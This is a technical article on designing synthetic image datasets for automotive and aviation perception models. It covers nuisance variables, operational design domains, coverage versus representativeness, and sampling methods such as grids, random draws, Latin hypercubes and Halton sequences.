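# Coverage of nuisance variables in synthetic datasets for perception models

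## Nuisance variables, coverage and the operational design domain

A perception model is a machine-learning program that uses sensor data, such as camera images, to describe the surroundings. It might draw a box around each car, or locate a pedestrian or the corners of a runway. The description should be correct whatever the light, weather or viewing angle. These are nuisance variables, meaning conditions that change the image but should not change the correct answer. Developers of automated cars and aircraft want their training and test images to include all the nuisance conditions that will occur in use. Road and flight recordings rarely include them all, so developers often generate the missing images by computer.

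### Perception models and their nuisance variables

Developers train most perception models by supervised learning, in which a person or program gives each image a label stating the correct answer. During training, the model produces an output for an image, a cost function measures the difference between the output and the label, and a learning algorithm adjusts the model's parameters to reduce that difference. Developers divide their labelled images into a training set, a validation set for choosing settings such as the number of layers, and a test set for measuring the finished model. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) wants the test set in safety-related applications to share no data with the other two. The model learns from night images only if the training set contains them, and the test score measures performance at night only if the test set does.

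An object detector, a common kind of perception model, outputs candidate boxes, each with a class ("car", "person") and a confidence score, and reports the boxes whose score exceeds a threshold. In *Detector Operating Behavior Inference via Data-Space Sampling*, Becker, Weiss and Hübner (2026) tested one unchanged person detector on labelled photographs degraded in 17 ways, including blur, noise, artificial weather and pixelation. The people stayed where they were, so the correct answers stayed the same, but the detector's behaviour shifted. The threshold that best balanced missed people against false alarms was about 0.27 on nearly clean images and about 0.05 on pixelated ones. A threshold tuned on clean photographs would therefore have been more than five times too high for the pixelated ones.

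Whether a variable is a nuisance depends on the task. Orientation is a nuisance in car detection, because a detector should recognize a car whichever way it faces. But pose estimation means working out an object's position and orientation, so there orientation is part of what the model has to predict. *SoK* (2021), a comparison of ways to represent vehicle orientation as numbers, trained models to predict the orientation labels in KITTI, a widely used set of German road recordings. Its training procedure also mirrored half of the images at random. Mirroring turns a left-facing car into a right-facing one, so an orientation label has to change with the image, although the label "car" stays the same.

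A car seen from the side needs a wider box than a car seen from behind, so orientation affects part of a detector's output. The detector should still find the car and fit the box to it at any orientation.

A variable can be a nuisance for one part of a system but not for the system as a whole. *How to design a dataset compliant with an ML-based system ODD?* (Cappi, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) describes a camera-based landing aid in which a detector finds the runway, a second stage locates the runway's four corners, and geometry then gives the aircraft's position. The aircraft's sideways offset from the centreline is a nuisance for the detector but part of the position the system computes. Cappi and colleagues also list scene elements that should have no influence on runway detection, such as the colour of the surrounding vegetation or the presence of mountains and water. If a model relies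 on one of these, they consider it a bias that developers should remove, for instance by changing the training data.

### A vehicle detector with 24 cells

For example, a camera-based vehicle detector might have only two nuisance variables, orientation and light. Orientation has eight sectors of 45° each: rear, front, left-facing, right-facing and the four diagonals between them. Light has three levels: day, dawn or dusk, and night. This gives 24 combinations, or cells, such as "right-facing at dawn or dusk". Adding rain, distance or road type would multiply the number of cells. EASA describes the same construction more generally, as dividing the space of operating conditions into "hyper-cubes", with one dimension per parameter, and counting the data points in each.

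Orientation here means which part of the vehicle faces the camera. It depends on the vehicle's position as well as its direction of travel. The camera sees only the rear of a car directly ahead, but it also sees some of the side of a car heading the same way two lanes over.

Ordinary driving data fills these cells very unevenly. KITTI is an extreme case. The survey *3D Object Detection for Autonomous Driving* (2021) points out that it was recorded only in daytime and on sunny days. All 16 cells for dawn, dusk and night are therefore empty. The eight daytime cells are also unevenly filled. In *Multi-View Priors for Learning Detectors from Sparse Viewpoint Data*, Pepik, Stark and colleagues (2013) tested their detectors first on a benchmark with images balanced across eight viewpoint bins, and then on KITTI as a realistic case with an unbalanced spread of viewpoints.

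The pattern comes from the roads, so other datasets share it. In nuScenes, another large driving dataset, car orientations cluster along two perpendicular axes, which *nuScenes* (2019) attributes to parked cars and cars in the same lane. Most vehicle headings in the Waymo dataset lie at 0° or 180°, a distribution that *3D Data Augmentation for Driving Scenes on Camera* (2023) calls "extremely imbalanced". In that work, inserting extra vehicles at random rotations made the headings more balanced, though still far from even. Headings match the camera-view sectors only roughly, but the skew towards front and rear views is clear.

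Lighting is easier to balance, since a project can collect more recordings at night. The driving dataset in *BDD100K* (2018) has about as many night videos as day videos, although most people almost certainly drive more during the day.

More driving on the same roads at the same hours would not change the proportions much, because it would add thousands of daytime rear views for every few side views at dusk.

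### Three different aims for a dataset

"Good coverage" can refer to any of three aims, and people often mix them up.

Representativeness is how closely the frequency of each condition in the dataset matches its frequency in real use. If 40% of the vehicles a camera will film are seen from behind in daylight, 40% of the examples in a representative dataset should be too.

Coverage, which aviation documents call completeness, is the share of required cells for which the dataset has enough examples. The developer specifies how many are enough, and methods of calculating coverage differ in other ways too.

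Even coverage, also known as uniform coverage, means about the same number of examples in every required cell. It is defined only once the designer states a scale for each variable. For example, dawn and dusk get as many images as the whole day if light is divided into three named levels, but would get a different number if it were divided into equal steps of measured brightness.

Suppose a developer has a budget of 2,400 images, each showing one vehicle. Suppose also that rear views by day make up 40% of real sightings, and right-facing vehicles at dawn or dusk 0.05%. (Both percentages are invented.) The three aims then lead to quite different datasets:

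| Aim | Rear view by day | Right-facing at dawn or dusk |
|---|---|---|
| Representativeness | 960 images | about 1 image |
| Full coverage, minimum 20 per cell | at least 20 | at least 20 |
| Even coverage | 100 images | 100 images |

If the developer draws the 2,400 images at random from real traffic, the chance that the dusk cell stays empty is (1 − 0.0005)^2400, or about 30%. The developer would need to draw 200,000 images at random to expect 100 in that cell, compared with 2,400 if the images were spread evenly across the cells.

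A dataset can also cover every condition without covering them evenly. *Improving Semantic Coverage in AI Test & Evaluation through Generative Augmentation* (2026) uses a small, deliberately uneven test set of 1,000 daytime and 100 night-time images from BDD100K. In a plain average over all the images, the night-time ones have a combined weight of one eleventh.

Representativeness is the right aim for some purposes. Moustafa, Bieshaar and colleagues, in *A Concept for Requirements-Driven Identification and Mitigation of Dataset Gaps*, write a model's overall risk as a weighted sum, which in terms of cells is

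R = Σ p(o) · R(o),

where R(o) is the model's average loss (its error, as a number) in cell o and p(o) is how often that cell occurs. When a test set matches the operating frequencies, the plain average over its images already estimates R, with no further calculation. The same average reveals very little about a cell with one image in it.

The goal of "covering the real distribution in all relevant directions" calls for at least full coverage, and for even coverage if the developer wants every cell to have equal support. The relevant directions are the nuisance variables and their combinations, and covering them means having examples across their whole range, including the parts that are rare in traffic. The real distribution determines which combinations can occur, but the dataset doesn't have to match their frequencies. A perfectly representative set of 2,400 images would have about one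 right-facing vehicle at dusk, which is too few to cover that combination.

With unlimited data, a representative dataset would eventually fill every cell that can occur and so reach full coverage. Real datasets are finite, and neighbouring video frames are so similar that a recording contains fewer distinct examples than images.

Official definitions of "representative" aren't always clear. EASA defines a representative dataset as one whose key characteristics have a distribution similar to that of the actual inputs, which agrees with the meaning above. Elsewhere in the same document, it asks for data sampled "uniformly (according to the right distribution)", which readers could easily take to mean even coverage. Cappi and colleagues quote a definition from the aviation standards work under which each parameter must match the *specified* distribution. If a designer specifies equal numbers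 everywhere, an evenly filled dataset meets that definition, even if real traffic is distributed very differently.

### The operational design domain

All of this depends on which cells are required, which the operational design domain (ODD) determines. The term comes from SAE J3016, the car industry's standard for levels of driving automation. According to Cappi and colleagues, the standard defines the ODD as the operating conditions in which a driving automation system, or one of its features, "is specifically designed to function". Those conditions include restrictions on environment, geography and time of day, and may require certain kinds of traffic or road to be present or absent.

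Changing the ODD can change a dataset's coverage figure even if the data stay the same. If the vehicle detector has to work at all hours, a daytime-only dataset can fill at most 8 of the 24 required cells, or one third. If the ODD is limited to daylight, only 8 cells are required and the same dataset could reach full coverage, but nobody may use the detector after sunset.

EASA adapted the definition for aviation. The SAE definition applies to a driving system or feature, while EASA's ODD applies to an "AI/ML constituent", a bounded set of hardware and software that contains at least one machine-learning model. EASA calls the conditions for the whole system the operational domain, and the constituent's ODD refines them. The ODD can narrow the conditions, for example by allowing the model only in better weather than the rest of the system can operate in. In exceptional cases it can widen the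 range of a parameter, if the extra data improves the model.

EASA also asks for more detail than SAE does. It describes an ODD as a set of operating parameters, each with a range and a distribution, and any dependencies between them, such as when one parameter's permitted range depends on another's value. An ODD can include properties of the camera and its images, such as brightness, contrast or blur from vibration. Cappi and colleagues use the term "image-level ODD" for a version that restates the operating conditions as properties of the model's input images.

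That detail matters because applicants will have to show that they have covered the domain. Stefani and colleagues (2026) note that EASA's guidelines require an applicant to demonstrate that the ODD is complete, while the ODD itself is often "a mere list". A list such as "rain, night, urban roads" doesn't specify how heavy the rain may be or whether rain at night needs its own images. A developer has to turn the list into variables with ranges before they can count the cells a dataset covers.

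For now, EASA's definitions are guidance. The agency opened a three-month consultation on its first regulatory proposal for AI in November 2025, according to AIN's *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation* (2025). EASA describes the proposal as detailed specifications for trustworthy AI, written in response to the European Union's AI Act.

### Synthetic data

A computer simulation or algorithm generates synthetic data as an alternative to recordings of the real world. For images, developers usually use techniques from video games. They build a three-dimensional scene, place a vehicle in it, set the vehicle's angle and the lighting, and render the view from a virtual camera. To fill the cell for right-facing vehicles at dusk, a developer turns the vehicle and lowers the sun, whereas a team with a camera car would have to wait for a right-facing vehicle to drive past at dusk.

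*Synthetic Datasets for Autonomous Driving* (Song, He and colleagues, 2023) gives several reasons why developers use synthetic data. Nobody can control the weather on a real road, so studying how fog or darkness affects a model takes a great deal of driving. Most recordings show routine traffic, and the situations that matter most for safety are rare. Labels are also expensive. The paper cites an average of $0.86 for outlining one segment of an image by hand. An image often has 15 to 30 segments, so labelling it costs roughly $13 to $26. A simulator places every object in the scene, so it can generate the labels automatically. Setting up the simulator costs more than photographing and labelling a single real image, but the cost per image falls as the number of images grows.

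Simulation can change one nuisance variable while keeping the rest of a scene fixed. An early example is the FRIDA dataset of 2010, which contains 18 virtual road scenes, each rendered once in clear air and four times with different fog, for 90 images in all. Only the fog changes within a scene. On a real road, the traffic and light would also have changed by the time the fog came in, so it would be difficult to tell whether the fog, the traffic or the light had caused a model to miss a car.

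Synthetic images differ from real photographs in ways that can make a model behave differently on the two, a weakness known as the domain gap. EASA accepts synthetic data to fill holes in a dataset, but says test data should ideally come from real recordings, with synthetic images added where appropriate, such as for conditions at or beyond the edge of an aircraft's flight envelope.

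## Turning operating conditions into variables and ranges

Before anyone can check a dataset against an ODD such as "city streets in dry weather, by day and by night", a developer must list the variables involved, choose a unit and a frame of reference for each (the point and directions from which to measure), and set limits. Some limits depend on other variables, and the developer must record those dependencies too. The result should be a list of data requirements that a dataset either meets or fails.

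### Listing the variables

Developers can start from a taxonomy, a published checklist of operating conditions arranged in a hierarchy. The main one for road vehicles is the international standard ISO 34503 (*Road Vehicles*, 2023). *A new Taxonomy for Automated Driving* (2024) lists the standard's top-level categories as scenery elements (such as the type of road), environmental conditions (such as weather and illumination) and dynamic elements (such as other road users). The standard drew on PAS 1883, a specification that BSI, the British standards body, published in 2020 as *Operational design domain (ODD) taxonomy for an automated driving system (ADS)*. BSI withdrew that version in March 2025 and replaced it with *PAS 1883:2025* (2025), a guide to using the ISO standard.

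A taxonomy can give numeric ranges for operating conditions as well as names. *Formalizing Operational Design Domains with the Pkl Language* (2025) reproduces a branch of ISO 34503 in which "light rain" ranges from 2.5 to 7.6 mm per hour.

The six-layer model (Scholtes and colleagues, 2021) instead sorts these conditions into the road network, roadside structures, temporary changes to either (such as roadworks), dynamic objects, environmental conditions and digital information. These layers mostly describe the world outside the vehicle. *Towards Safer Cities* (Kroth, Martinez and Peters, 2026) adds categories for the recording vehicle and the driving scenario, because the position of the sensors affects what a dataset contains. In aviation, *Data-centric Operational Design Domain Characterization for Machine Learning-based Aeronautical Products* (Kaakai, Adibhatla and colleagues, 2023) groups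 parameters as environmental, operational and "system health". The last group leads designers to consider whether the machine learning model has to cope with a failing sensor.

Not every entry in a taxonomy belongs in every ODD. *Formalization of Operational Domain and Operational Design Domain for Automated Vehicles* (2024) argues that ISO 34503 and PAS 1883 are misnamed because they list the attributes of operational domains in general, while an ODD is what a designer specifies for one system. For the vehicle detector, a designer might take street lighting from the scenery branch, sun and rain from the environmental branch, and vehicle type from the dynamic branch. The angle from which the camera sees a vehicle depends on the positions and directions of two road users, so the designer has to derive it.

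### Illumination

"Day or night" is too coarse a lighting variable, although many recordings have no finer label. In nuScenes, for instance, the only lighting label is "Night". *Solar Altitude Guided Scene Illumination* (Doğan, Hoh and colleagues, 2025) replaces it with sun elevation, the angle of the sun above the horizon, which is negative after sunset. A program can compute this angle from the vehicle's position and the time, so nobody has to label the images. The traditional stages of twilight are ranges of this angle: civil twilight runs from 0° to −6°, nautical twilight from −6° to −12° and astronomical twilight from −12° to −18°. *What Demands Attention in Urban Street Scenes?* (2025) describes a collection of 35,000 images that uses these three stages plus daytime and night.

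Equal steps of sun elevation make a poor scale, because the light changes quickly around sunrise and sunset and hardly at all when the sun is high. Doğan and colleagues, who wanted to control the lighting in generated images, cut the range at −6°, −4° and −2°. This gave K = 4 bins of very unequal width. They then converted each elevation a to a number between 0 and 1:

â = (Q(a) + R(a)) / K,

where Q(a) is the number of complete bins below a, and R(a) is how far a lies through its own bin, from 0 to 1. An elevation of −3° is halfway through the third bin, so â = (2 + 0.5)/4 = 0.625.

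The choice of scale changes what "even coverage" means. A designer who spreads images evenly over â puts half of them between −6° and −2°, because those four degrees fill half of the scale. Spreading them evenly over degrees from −18° to 60° would put about 5% there. Doğan and colleagues chose such coarse bins partly because nuScenes has little twilight and no sunrise. Where the data allow, they recommend 2° steps from −12° to at least +6°.

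Sun elevation predicts the amount of light only if the weather is constant, an assumption Doğan and colleagues make. A heavily overcast noon can be darker than a clear evening. A designer who needs the actual amount of light can use illuminance, the light falling on a surface, measured in lux. *Standard No. 127; Automatic emergency braking systems for light vehicles*, a US rule in the online Code of Federal Regulations (eCFR), uses illuminance to define its test conditions. It applies to most cars built from September 2029. Daylight tests take place at 2,000 lux or more and dark tests at 0.2 lux or less. Neither covers the ten-thousandfold range in between, which includes most of dusk and most lamp-lit streets.

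Illuminance should be sampled on a logarithmic scale, where the untested range spans four tenfold bands. On a linear scale up to the 100,000 lux of full sunshine, that range would take up only 2%, so a dataset sampled evenly across the scale would contain very few dusk scenes.

Two cars passing each other at sunset have the same sun elevation and the same illuminance, but only one is driving into the sun. So the designer also needs a glare angle, the horizontal angle between the sun and the camera's direction. The braking rule excludes tests in which the car drives within 25° of directly towards or away from the sun while the sun is less than 15° above the horizon. That removes 100° of the 360° of possible headings, or 28%. A detector for all-day use will operate at those headings every clear evening, so its dataset should include them.

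Artificial light needs its own variables. The rule's lux figure excludes the test car's lights, and the dark tests run separately with lower and upper beams. A designer might record the camera vehicle's headlamp setting, whether there are street lamps, and whether an oncoming car has its headlamps on.

Operating conditions such as weather and time of day describe the scene, but the model receives only pixels. Pixel brightness depends roughly on the light from the scene multiplied by exposure time and gain (the amplification of the sensor's signal). A camera with automatic exposure raises one or both in the dark, so a night image can be as bright on average as an afternoon one, but with more noise and motion blur. For the image-level operational design domain (ODD), Cappi and colleagues suggest translating weather into image contrast and brightness. They ask for a documented reason for each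 translation, and for ranges that cover all the weather the ODD allows. The distribution within a range may differ by location, for example between Toulouse and Montreal.

| Variable | Unit and frame | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Sun elevation | degrees above the horizon | cloud, lamps |
| Illuminance | lux on the road surface | the direction of the light |
| Glare angle | degrees between the sun and the camera's axis | whether cloud hides the sun |
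| Artificial light | headlamp setting, street lamps, oncoming lights | daylight |
| Image brightness and contrast | mean and standard deviation of pixel values | why the image is dark or flat |

A designer needs scene variables as well as image statistics, because images of a foggy noon and a lamp-lit street can have the same mean and standard deviation.

The table should also have a column for the reference frame. *Addressing Camera Sensors Faults in Vision-Based Navigation* (2025), which concerns spacecraft cameras, includes one, giving the sun's direction relative to the local ground and the craft's rotation relative to its own body. Mistakes in units are hard to find later. If someone enters a sun elevation of 0.5 radians (29°) in a column of degrees, the image counts as one taken at sunset. A range check will not catch the mistake, because the wrong value lies inside the permitted range.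 Kaakai and colleagues call such points "inliers".

### Vehicle orientation

A map or simulator usually stores a vehicle's heading as a direction on the ground, not as the side that faces the camera. A northbound car shows its rear to a camera following it, its front to a southbound camera, and its right side to a camera facing west from a side street. The view angle v combines three quantities:

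v = h − c − b,

where h is the vehicle's heading, c is the direction in which the camera points, and b is the vehicle's bearing from the camera's axis, counted as positive to the right. The camera sees the rear at v = 0°, the right side at 90°, the front at 180° and the left side at −90°.

The viewing angle v depends on the car's bearing as well as its heading, which is easy to forget. The car two lanes over from the earlier example is 7 m to the right and heading the same way as the camera. At 30 m ahead its bearing is 13°, so v = −13°, which falls in the rear sector (−22.5° to 22.5°). At 10 m ahead its bearing is 35°, and both its rear and left side are visible. The car moves from one sector to the next at about 17 m without turning.

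A designer filling a particular cell should choose v first and then solve for the heading. A right-facing car at a bearing of 20° needs a heading of 110° relative to the camera's direction. If a script gave every "right-facing" car a heading of 90°, a car at a bearing of 30° would have v = 60° and fall in a diagonal sector, so the count for the right-facing cell would be too high.

Camera height also affects which parts of an object are visible. From 10 m away, a camera mounted 3 m up looks down at about 9° on the roof of a 1.5 m tall car, while a camera at roof height cannot see the roof. Kroth and colleagues point out that trucks and trams can carry sensors higher than cars can, so software trained on images from cars may transfer poorly to them. A dataset for several types of vehicle therefore needs camera height, or the vertical view angle, as another variable.

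### Limits, margins and dependencies in aircraft landing

To set the limits on operating conditions for their landing aid, Cappi and colleagues start with a "generic landing approach cone", which is based on aeronautical standards and has six ranges. Three limit the aircraft's distance along the runway's centreline and its sideways and vertical angles from the aiming point. The other three limit its attitude: pitch (nose up or down), roll (banking) and yaw (nose left or right of the runway's direction). Because the position limits are angles, the permitted region narrows as the aircraft approaches. A sideways angle of 4° allows an offset of about 390 m at three nautical miles, but only 10 m at 0.08 nautical miles.

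Cappi and colleagues then restricted the ODD in two steps. They first limited it to runways with a "piano" (a row of stripes near the threshold), and required the whole runway to be in view and the aircraft to be inside the cone of only one runway. They then limited it to clear daylight, because their image source, Google Earth Studio, offered neither bad weather nor realistic night scenes. Restrictions like these also limit when pilots can use the aid, so the team refers them back to the designers of the whole system.

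To carry the ranges down to image level, they project the runway's corners through a model of the camera. One matrix converts positions in the world into positions relative to the camera, and a second converts those into pixels. For an object facing the camera, the result is approximately

width in pixels = f × width in metres / distance,

where f is the focal length in pixels. A 1,024-pixel image with a 60° field of view has f = 512 / tan 30°, or about 887. A runway 45 m wide is then about 7 pixels wide from 6 km and about 140 from 280 m. "Between 280 m and 6 km" has become a range of sizes that a program can check in each image.

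The dataset in this example is LARD, short for Landing Approach Runway Detection, which Ducoffe, Carrere and colleagues (2025), in *LARD*, describe. Its second version came out in March 2026. Bougacha, Delhomme and colleagues (2026), in *LARD 2.0*, write that parts of the original definition, particularly the way it sampled images, had led to unrealistic landings. The new version has different limits:

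| Parameter | First version | LARD 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Distance | 0.15 to 5.6 km from the aiming point | 0.28 to 6 km from the threshold |
| Lateral path angle | −4° to 4° | −3° to 3° |
| Vertical path angle | −3.8° to −2.2° | −5.2° to −1.8° |
| Pitch | −8° to 0° | −15° to 5° |
| Yaw | −10° to 10° | ±24° beyond 2.5 km, ±18.5° nearer |
| Roll | −10° to 10° | ±30° beyond 4.5 km, ±15° from 4.5 to 2.5 km, ±10° nearer |

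Only the lateral angle range narrowed, although Bougacha and colleagues describe the cone as tighter. The other angular ranges grew or, for roll close to the runway, stayed the same. More importantly, yaw and roll limits now depend on distance. An aircraft 5 km out may still be banking to line up with the runway, while one about to land should be nearly level. Six independent ranges can't represent this because they would either exclude the ordinary bank at 5 km or include a dangerous one at 300 m.

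The new version also measures distance from a different point. The aiming point lies 300 m beyond the threshold (the start of the runway). Taken literally, the old minimum of about 150 m from the aiming point puts the aircraft 150 m past the threshold, with the near corners of the runway behind the camera. That contradicts the rule that the whole runway must be in view. The new minimum is 280 m before the threshold.

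In *Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data*, Christensen, Köster and colleagues (2026) separate an operational design domain (ODD) into a taxonomy of parameters and ranges and an "ontology" of the relations between them. They write that experts can often state the ranges, but that some relations are almost impossible to define beforehand, for example when they depend on the weather. They therefore derive the ODD from recorded data. Each recorded condition gets a bell-shaped function that measures how close a new condition is to it, and a new condition belongs to the ODD if the combined score passes a threshold. This method can capture relations that nobody wrote down, but a rare condition missing from the recordings will probably fall outside the ODD.

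Even well-chosen limits need margins. Bougacha and colleagues render each pose in five image sources, whose runway positions can differ by a few metres, so a pose just inside the cone in one source can be just outside it in another. The effect of one rotation also depends on the others. If an aircraft banks by 30° and then rotates 15° nose-down about its own wing axis, its nose also swings sideways by about 7.6° (the angle whose tangent is tan 15° × sin 30°).

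They therefore added tolerances around the limits, and a category called "Extended ODD" for cases where a parameter is outside its normal range but within twice the limit. With a roll limit of ±10°, a roll of 15° is in the Extended ODD and a roll of 25° is outside it. Doubling the limit is straightforward for ranges centred on zero. For the vertical path angle, however, twice the −1.8° limit is −3.6°, which is inside the normal range. A designer copying the idea would have to double the width of the range about its centre instead.

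LARD 2.0 includes airports with several runways and applies these labels to each runway separately, so one image can contain a runway inside the ODD and another in the extended band. The band is useful in testing because missing a runway just beyond the limit is less serious than missing one well inside it. It also helps in training by giving the model examples from just beyond the limit.

Bougacha and colleagues still assume good weather in LARD 2.0 because they wanted to compare all five image sources, and some of those can't produce night or bad weather. The dataset's coverage of position and attitude therefore doesn't show how a model would perform at dusk or in rain.

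### Requirements that someone can check

*Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (Borg et al., 2022) sets out the data requirements for SMIRK, a demonstration pedestrian emergency-braking system that runs only in a simulator and whose recognition component was trained on synthetic images. The ODD is deliberately easy: a rural single-lane road, clear daytime weather with the sun overhead, a top speed of 70 km/h, and at most one pedestrian.

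Borg and colleagues group their data requirements under four headings: relevant, complete, balanced and accurate. Under "complete", the images must show pedestrians at all distances from 10 to 100 m, at paces from standing still to running at 15 km/h, and from every angle at which the car's sensors can capture an upright person. Under "accurate", no bounding box may be more than 10% larger in any dimension than the smallest box that contains the whole pedestrian. Most of the list comes from earlier work by Gauerhof and colleagues, which asked for "sufficient" ranges. Borg and colleagues removed that word to make the requirements more specific. A matrix links the data requirements to the safety requirements they support. For example, the data requirement on viewing angles supports the safety requirement to recognise pedestrians whatever their upright pose.

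Requirements this precise can reveal gaps in the data. The scripts for generating pedestrian images use speeds of 1, 2, 3 and 4 m/s, or 3.6 to 14.4 km/h. None of the pedestrians stands still, although the requirement includes stationary pedestrians, which Borg and colleagues call a known difficulty for some detection systems. If the requirement had been only "sufficient variation in pace", nobody could have shown that anything was missing.

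The viewing angles are harder to check because the scripts define angles relative to the road, while the requirement concerns what the sensors capture. In the scripts, pedestrians cross at seven angles to the road, from 30° to 150° in steps of 20°. The camera has a 45° field of view, so its view of a pedestrian crossing at 90° changes from about 67° to 113° between one edge of the image and the other. To determine which viewing angles the dataset contains, someone has to convert every position along every path. Other requirements remain loose, such as the one on occlusion, which specifies "different levels" without giving percentages.

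Kroth and colleagues worked on real recordings for urban trucks and trams. They derived a target ODD from the situations that the vehicles must handle, compared it with the conditions in existing datasets, and planned new recordings to fill the gaps. Using map data, they found 33 roundabouts that trucks can use and 49 tram crossings within 10 km of the centre of Darmstadt, Germany. By comparison, nuScenes contains four roundabouts and TruckScenes, a dataset recorded from a truck, contains ten. The team also looked for junctions where both roads are about 2.5 m wide, since European trucks may be up to 2.55 m wide.

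Kroth and colleagues' process works best for fixed features. They rate the road network as very easy to plan for, environmental conditions as moderately easy, and other road users as hard. For example, a camera crew can choose a roundabout from a map, but can't choose the orientation of the trucks they will encounter there.

### Deciding which variables matter

A taxonomy has far more entries than a dataset can vary, so designers need reasons for choosing which to include. Many choices rest on expert judgement. Cappi and colleagues sort the things a person uses to recognise a runway into primary concepts, which have to be present, such as the four-sided shape and the main markings, and secondary ones, which can help, such as a control tower. The sorting changes with distance, because the piano (the stripes at the runway threshold) and the runway number may be invisible from several kilometres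 away.

Tyre marks, a secondary concept, help people find a runway, and a model may learn to use them too, but some runways have few. Cappi and colleagues therefore want the model to work without them, which makes the amount of tyre marking a nuisance variable. Colleagues can also catch omissions by inspecting the requirements. In the SMIRK project, a formal review added two requirements, that the component must recognise pedestrians of any size and that it must recognise them whatever their appearance.

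Accident data are a second source. Kroth and colleagues include tram crossings partly because tram accidents often happen there. But accident records mostly reflect human driving, so they may omit possible causes of detector failure that rarely affect people, such as the colour of a bus. The SMIRK team took its pedestrian types from the simulator's object catalogue, without using accident statistics or traffic observations. Every road worker in that catalogue is a man and every child is a boy. This shortcut is reasonable for a system that will only run in the same simulator, but it would leave out girls if the system were used on real roads.

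Sensitivity tests measure the effect on the model directly. A tester changes one variable, keeps the rest of the scene fixed, and records how much the output changes. Becker and colleagues did this with their degraded photographs, and their person detector proved clearly sensitive to pixelation. Moustafa and colleagues define a "triggering condition" as one in which the probability of an error exceeds a set threshold. They count performance in a part of the ODD as acceptable if

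P(s ≥ τ | o) ≥ 1 − α,

where s is the model's score under conditions o, τ is the minimum acceptable score, and 1 − α is the required confidence, such as 95%. They propose testing with synthetic images, finding the conditions that fail, and revising both the data and the requirements.

Varying one condition at a time can miss effects that appear only in combination. A tester who turned the camera through every direction at noon would find no glare and might drop the glare angle from the list. With the sun 5° above the horizon, the same test could find glare. Sensitivity tests also need a model and a first list of variables, so they can refine the experts' choices but can't replace them.

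### When a variable is missing

Suppose the vehicle detector's list includes sun elevation but not glare angle, and every low-sun image has the sun behind the camera. The low-sun cells are full and coverage is 100%. The detector then fails when a car drives west at sunset with the sun in front of the camera, even though the conditions were inside the ODD and covered by the dataset according to the listed variables.

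Kaakai and colleagues use the term "novelty" for data that fall inside an ODD as written but would fall outside it if the description included another parameter. A system may also treat data as outside the ODD when a better description would have included them. A missing variable can therefore make an ODD too wide or too narrow. A wrong limit causes similar problems. In their example, the ODD for a take-off system ends at Mach 0.4, but heavy cargo aircraft often exceed that speed during take-off. Either the designers meant to exclude cargo aircraft, or they missed a requirement and will discover it in operation.

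*Toward an Agricultural Operational Design Domain* (2025) describes two modes in OpenODD, a format from the standards association ASAM, for handling conditions the designer has not specified. Restrictive mode excludes them from the ODD, while permissive mode includes them, so a forgotten condition becomes part of the ODD even though nobody asked for images of it. Excluding a condition such as glare protects people only if the car can recognise it and hand over control.

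Designers can reduce the risk of missing a variable by reviewing the list after each unexplained failure, but no list drawn up by people is certain to include everything a neural network responds to. Each added variable also multiplies the number of cells to cover. Adding four glare sectors would raise the vehicle detector's total from 24 cells to 96, and adding three headlamp settings as well would raise it to 288.

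## Choosing which combinations to generate

A list of variables and ranges does not determine which images to generate. Suppose the designer of the vehicle detector adds five weather types (clear, overcast, rain, fog and snow) to the eight orientations and three light levels, which makes 8 × 3 × 5 = 120 combinations. Eight images could include every orientation, light level and weather type, but they would cover only 8 of the 120 combinations.

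Each added variable multiplies the number of possible combinations, so ten variables with five values each give almost ten million. At one image per second, a computer would need 113 days to render one image of each. Designers therefore need a rule for choosing combinations, called a sampling design.

### Full grids

A full grid contains every combination. For the vehicle detector, it takes 120 images at one per combination, or 12,000 at 100 per combination, and gives both full and even coverage.

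Grids work well when only a few variables change. *BYO-Eval* (2025), a method for building test images for vision-language models, renders every combination of the variables under test. One of its examples combines counts from one to four with five levels of blur, for 20 combinations. *What Makes a Gavagai?* (2026) uses a larger grid of 1,600 generated animal pictures, one for each combination of shape, imaging conditions, texture and pattern.

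The computation needed rises quickly as more conditions are combined. *Learning Capability Boundaries of Vehicle Perception under Adverse Weather* (Li, Cao and colleagues, 2026) edits KITTI photographs to add fog, darkness, rain, falling snow or snow on the ground, each at nine intensities. Combining three of these conditions gives 9 × 9 × 9 = 729 settings. The detector has to run on all 7,481 photographs at each setting, so one grid for one detector takes about 5.5 million runs.

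Those 729 settings still include only nine values of fog, so a weakness between two neighbouring values could go unnoticed. A designer can reduce this risk by drawing a random value inside each cell, such as any angle in a 45° sector, instead of always using the midpoint.

### Independent random draws

The simplest alternative is to pick a random value for every variable in each image. This needs no planning, and the designer can stop or add more images at any point. If the goal is only an average score, it also works with any number of variables, because the error of the average depends on the number of images and the spread of the scores, not on the number of variables.

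Random drawing is an inefficient way to fill cells, however. Suppose each draw is equally likely to land in any of the 120 cells. Once k cells are full, the chance that the next image lands in an empty one is (120 − k)/120, so the average wait for a new cell is 120/(120 − k) images. Adding up the waits from k = 0 to k = 119 gives

120/120 + 120/119 + … + 120/1 = 120 × (1 + 1/2 + … + 1/120) ≈ 644.

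This is the coupon collector's problem. Most of the images are needed to fill the later cells. The first 60 cells take about 83 images on average, while the last cell alone takes 120. After 120 images, about 44 cells are still empty. The designer would need about 930 images for a 95% chance of filling every cell.

These figures assume even odds. Drawing from real traffic, where some cells are thousands of times rarer than others, would take far longer.

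### Latin hypercubes and low-discrepancy sequences

A Latin hypercube spreads the images evenly across the range of each variable, taken separately. For N images, the designer divides every variable's range into N equal slices, puts one image in each slice, and matches the slices of different variables at random. With 120 images, each orientation sector gets exactly 15, each light level 40 and each weather type 24.

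A Latin hypercube still leaves the combinations to chance, so about 41 of the 120 cells would be empty, hardly better than with independent draws. The designer also has to choose N in advance. The method suits problems in which the variables act mostly separately.

Low-discrepancy sequences spread points evenly through all the variables together, and the designer can extend them one image at a time. The simplest kind writes the image number in base 2, reverses the digits, and places them after the binary point. Image 1 becomes 0.1 in binary, or 1/2; image 2 (binary 10) becomes 0.01, or 1/4; and image 3 (binary 11) becomes 0.11, or 3/4. The next values are 1/8, 5/8, 3/8 and 7/8, so new points keep filling the gaps left by earlier ones. A Halton sequence does this in base 2 for the first variable, base 3 for the second, base 5 for the third, and so on through the prime numbers.

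For the vehicle detector, a Halton sequence happens to cover the cells as evenly as a grid. The sector depends only on the remainder when the image number is divided by 8, the light level on the remainder after dividing by 3, and the weather on the remainder after dividing by 5. Since no two of these divisors share a common factor, any 120 consecutive images fill each of the 120 cells exactly once. With a sixth weather type, the sequence would no longer match the grid exactly, but the images would still spread fairly evenly.

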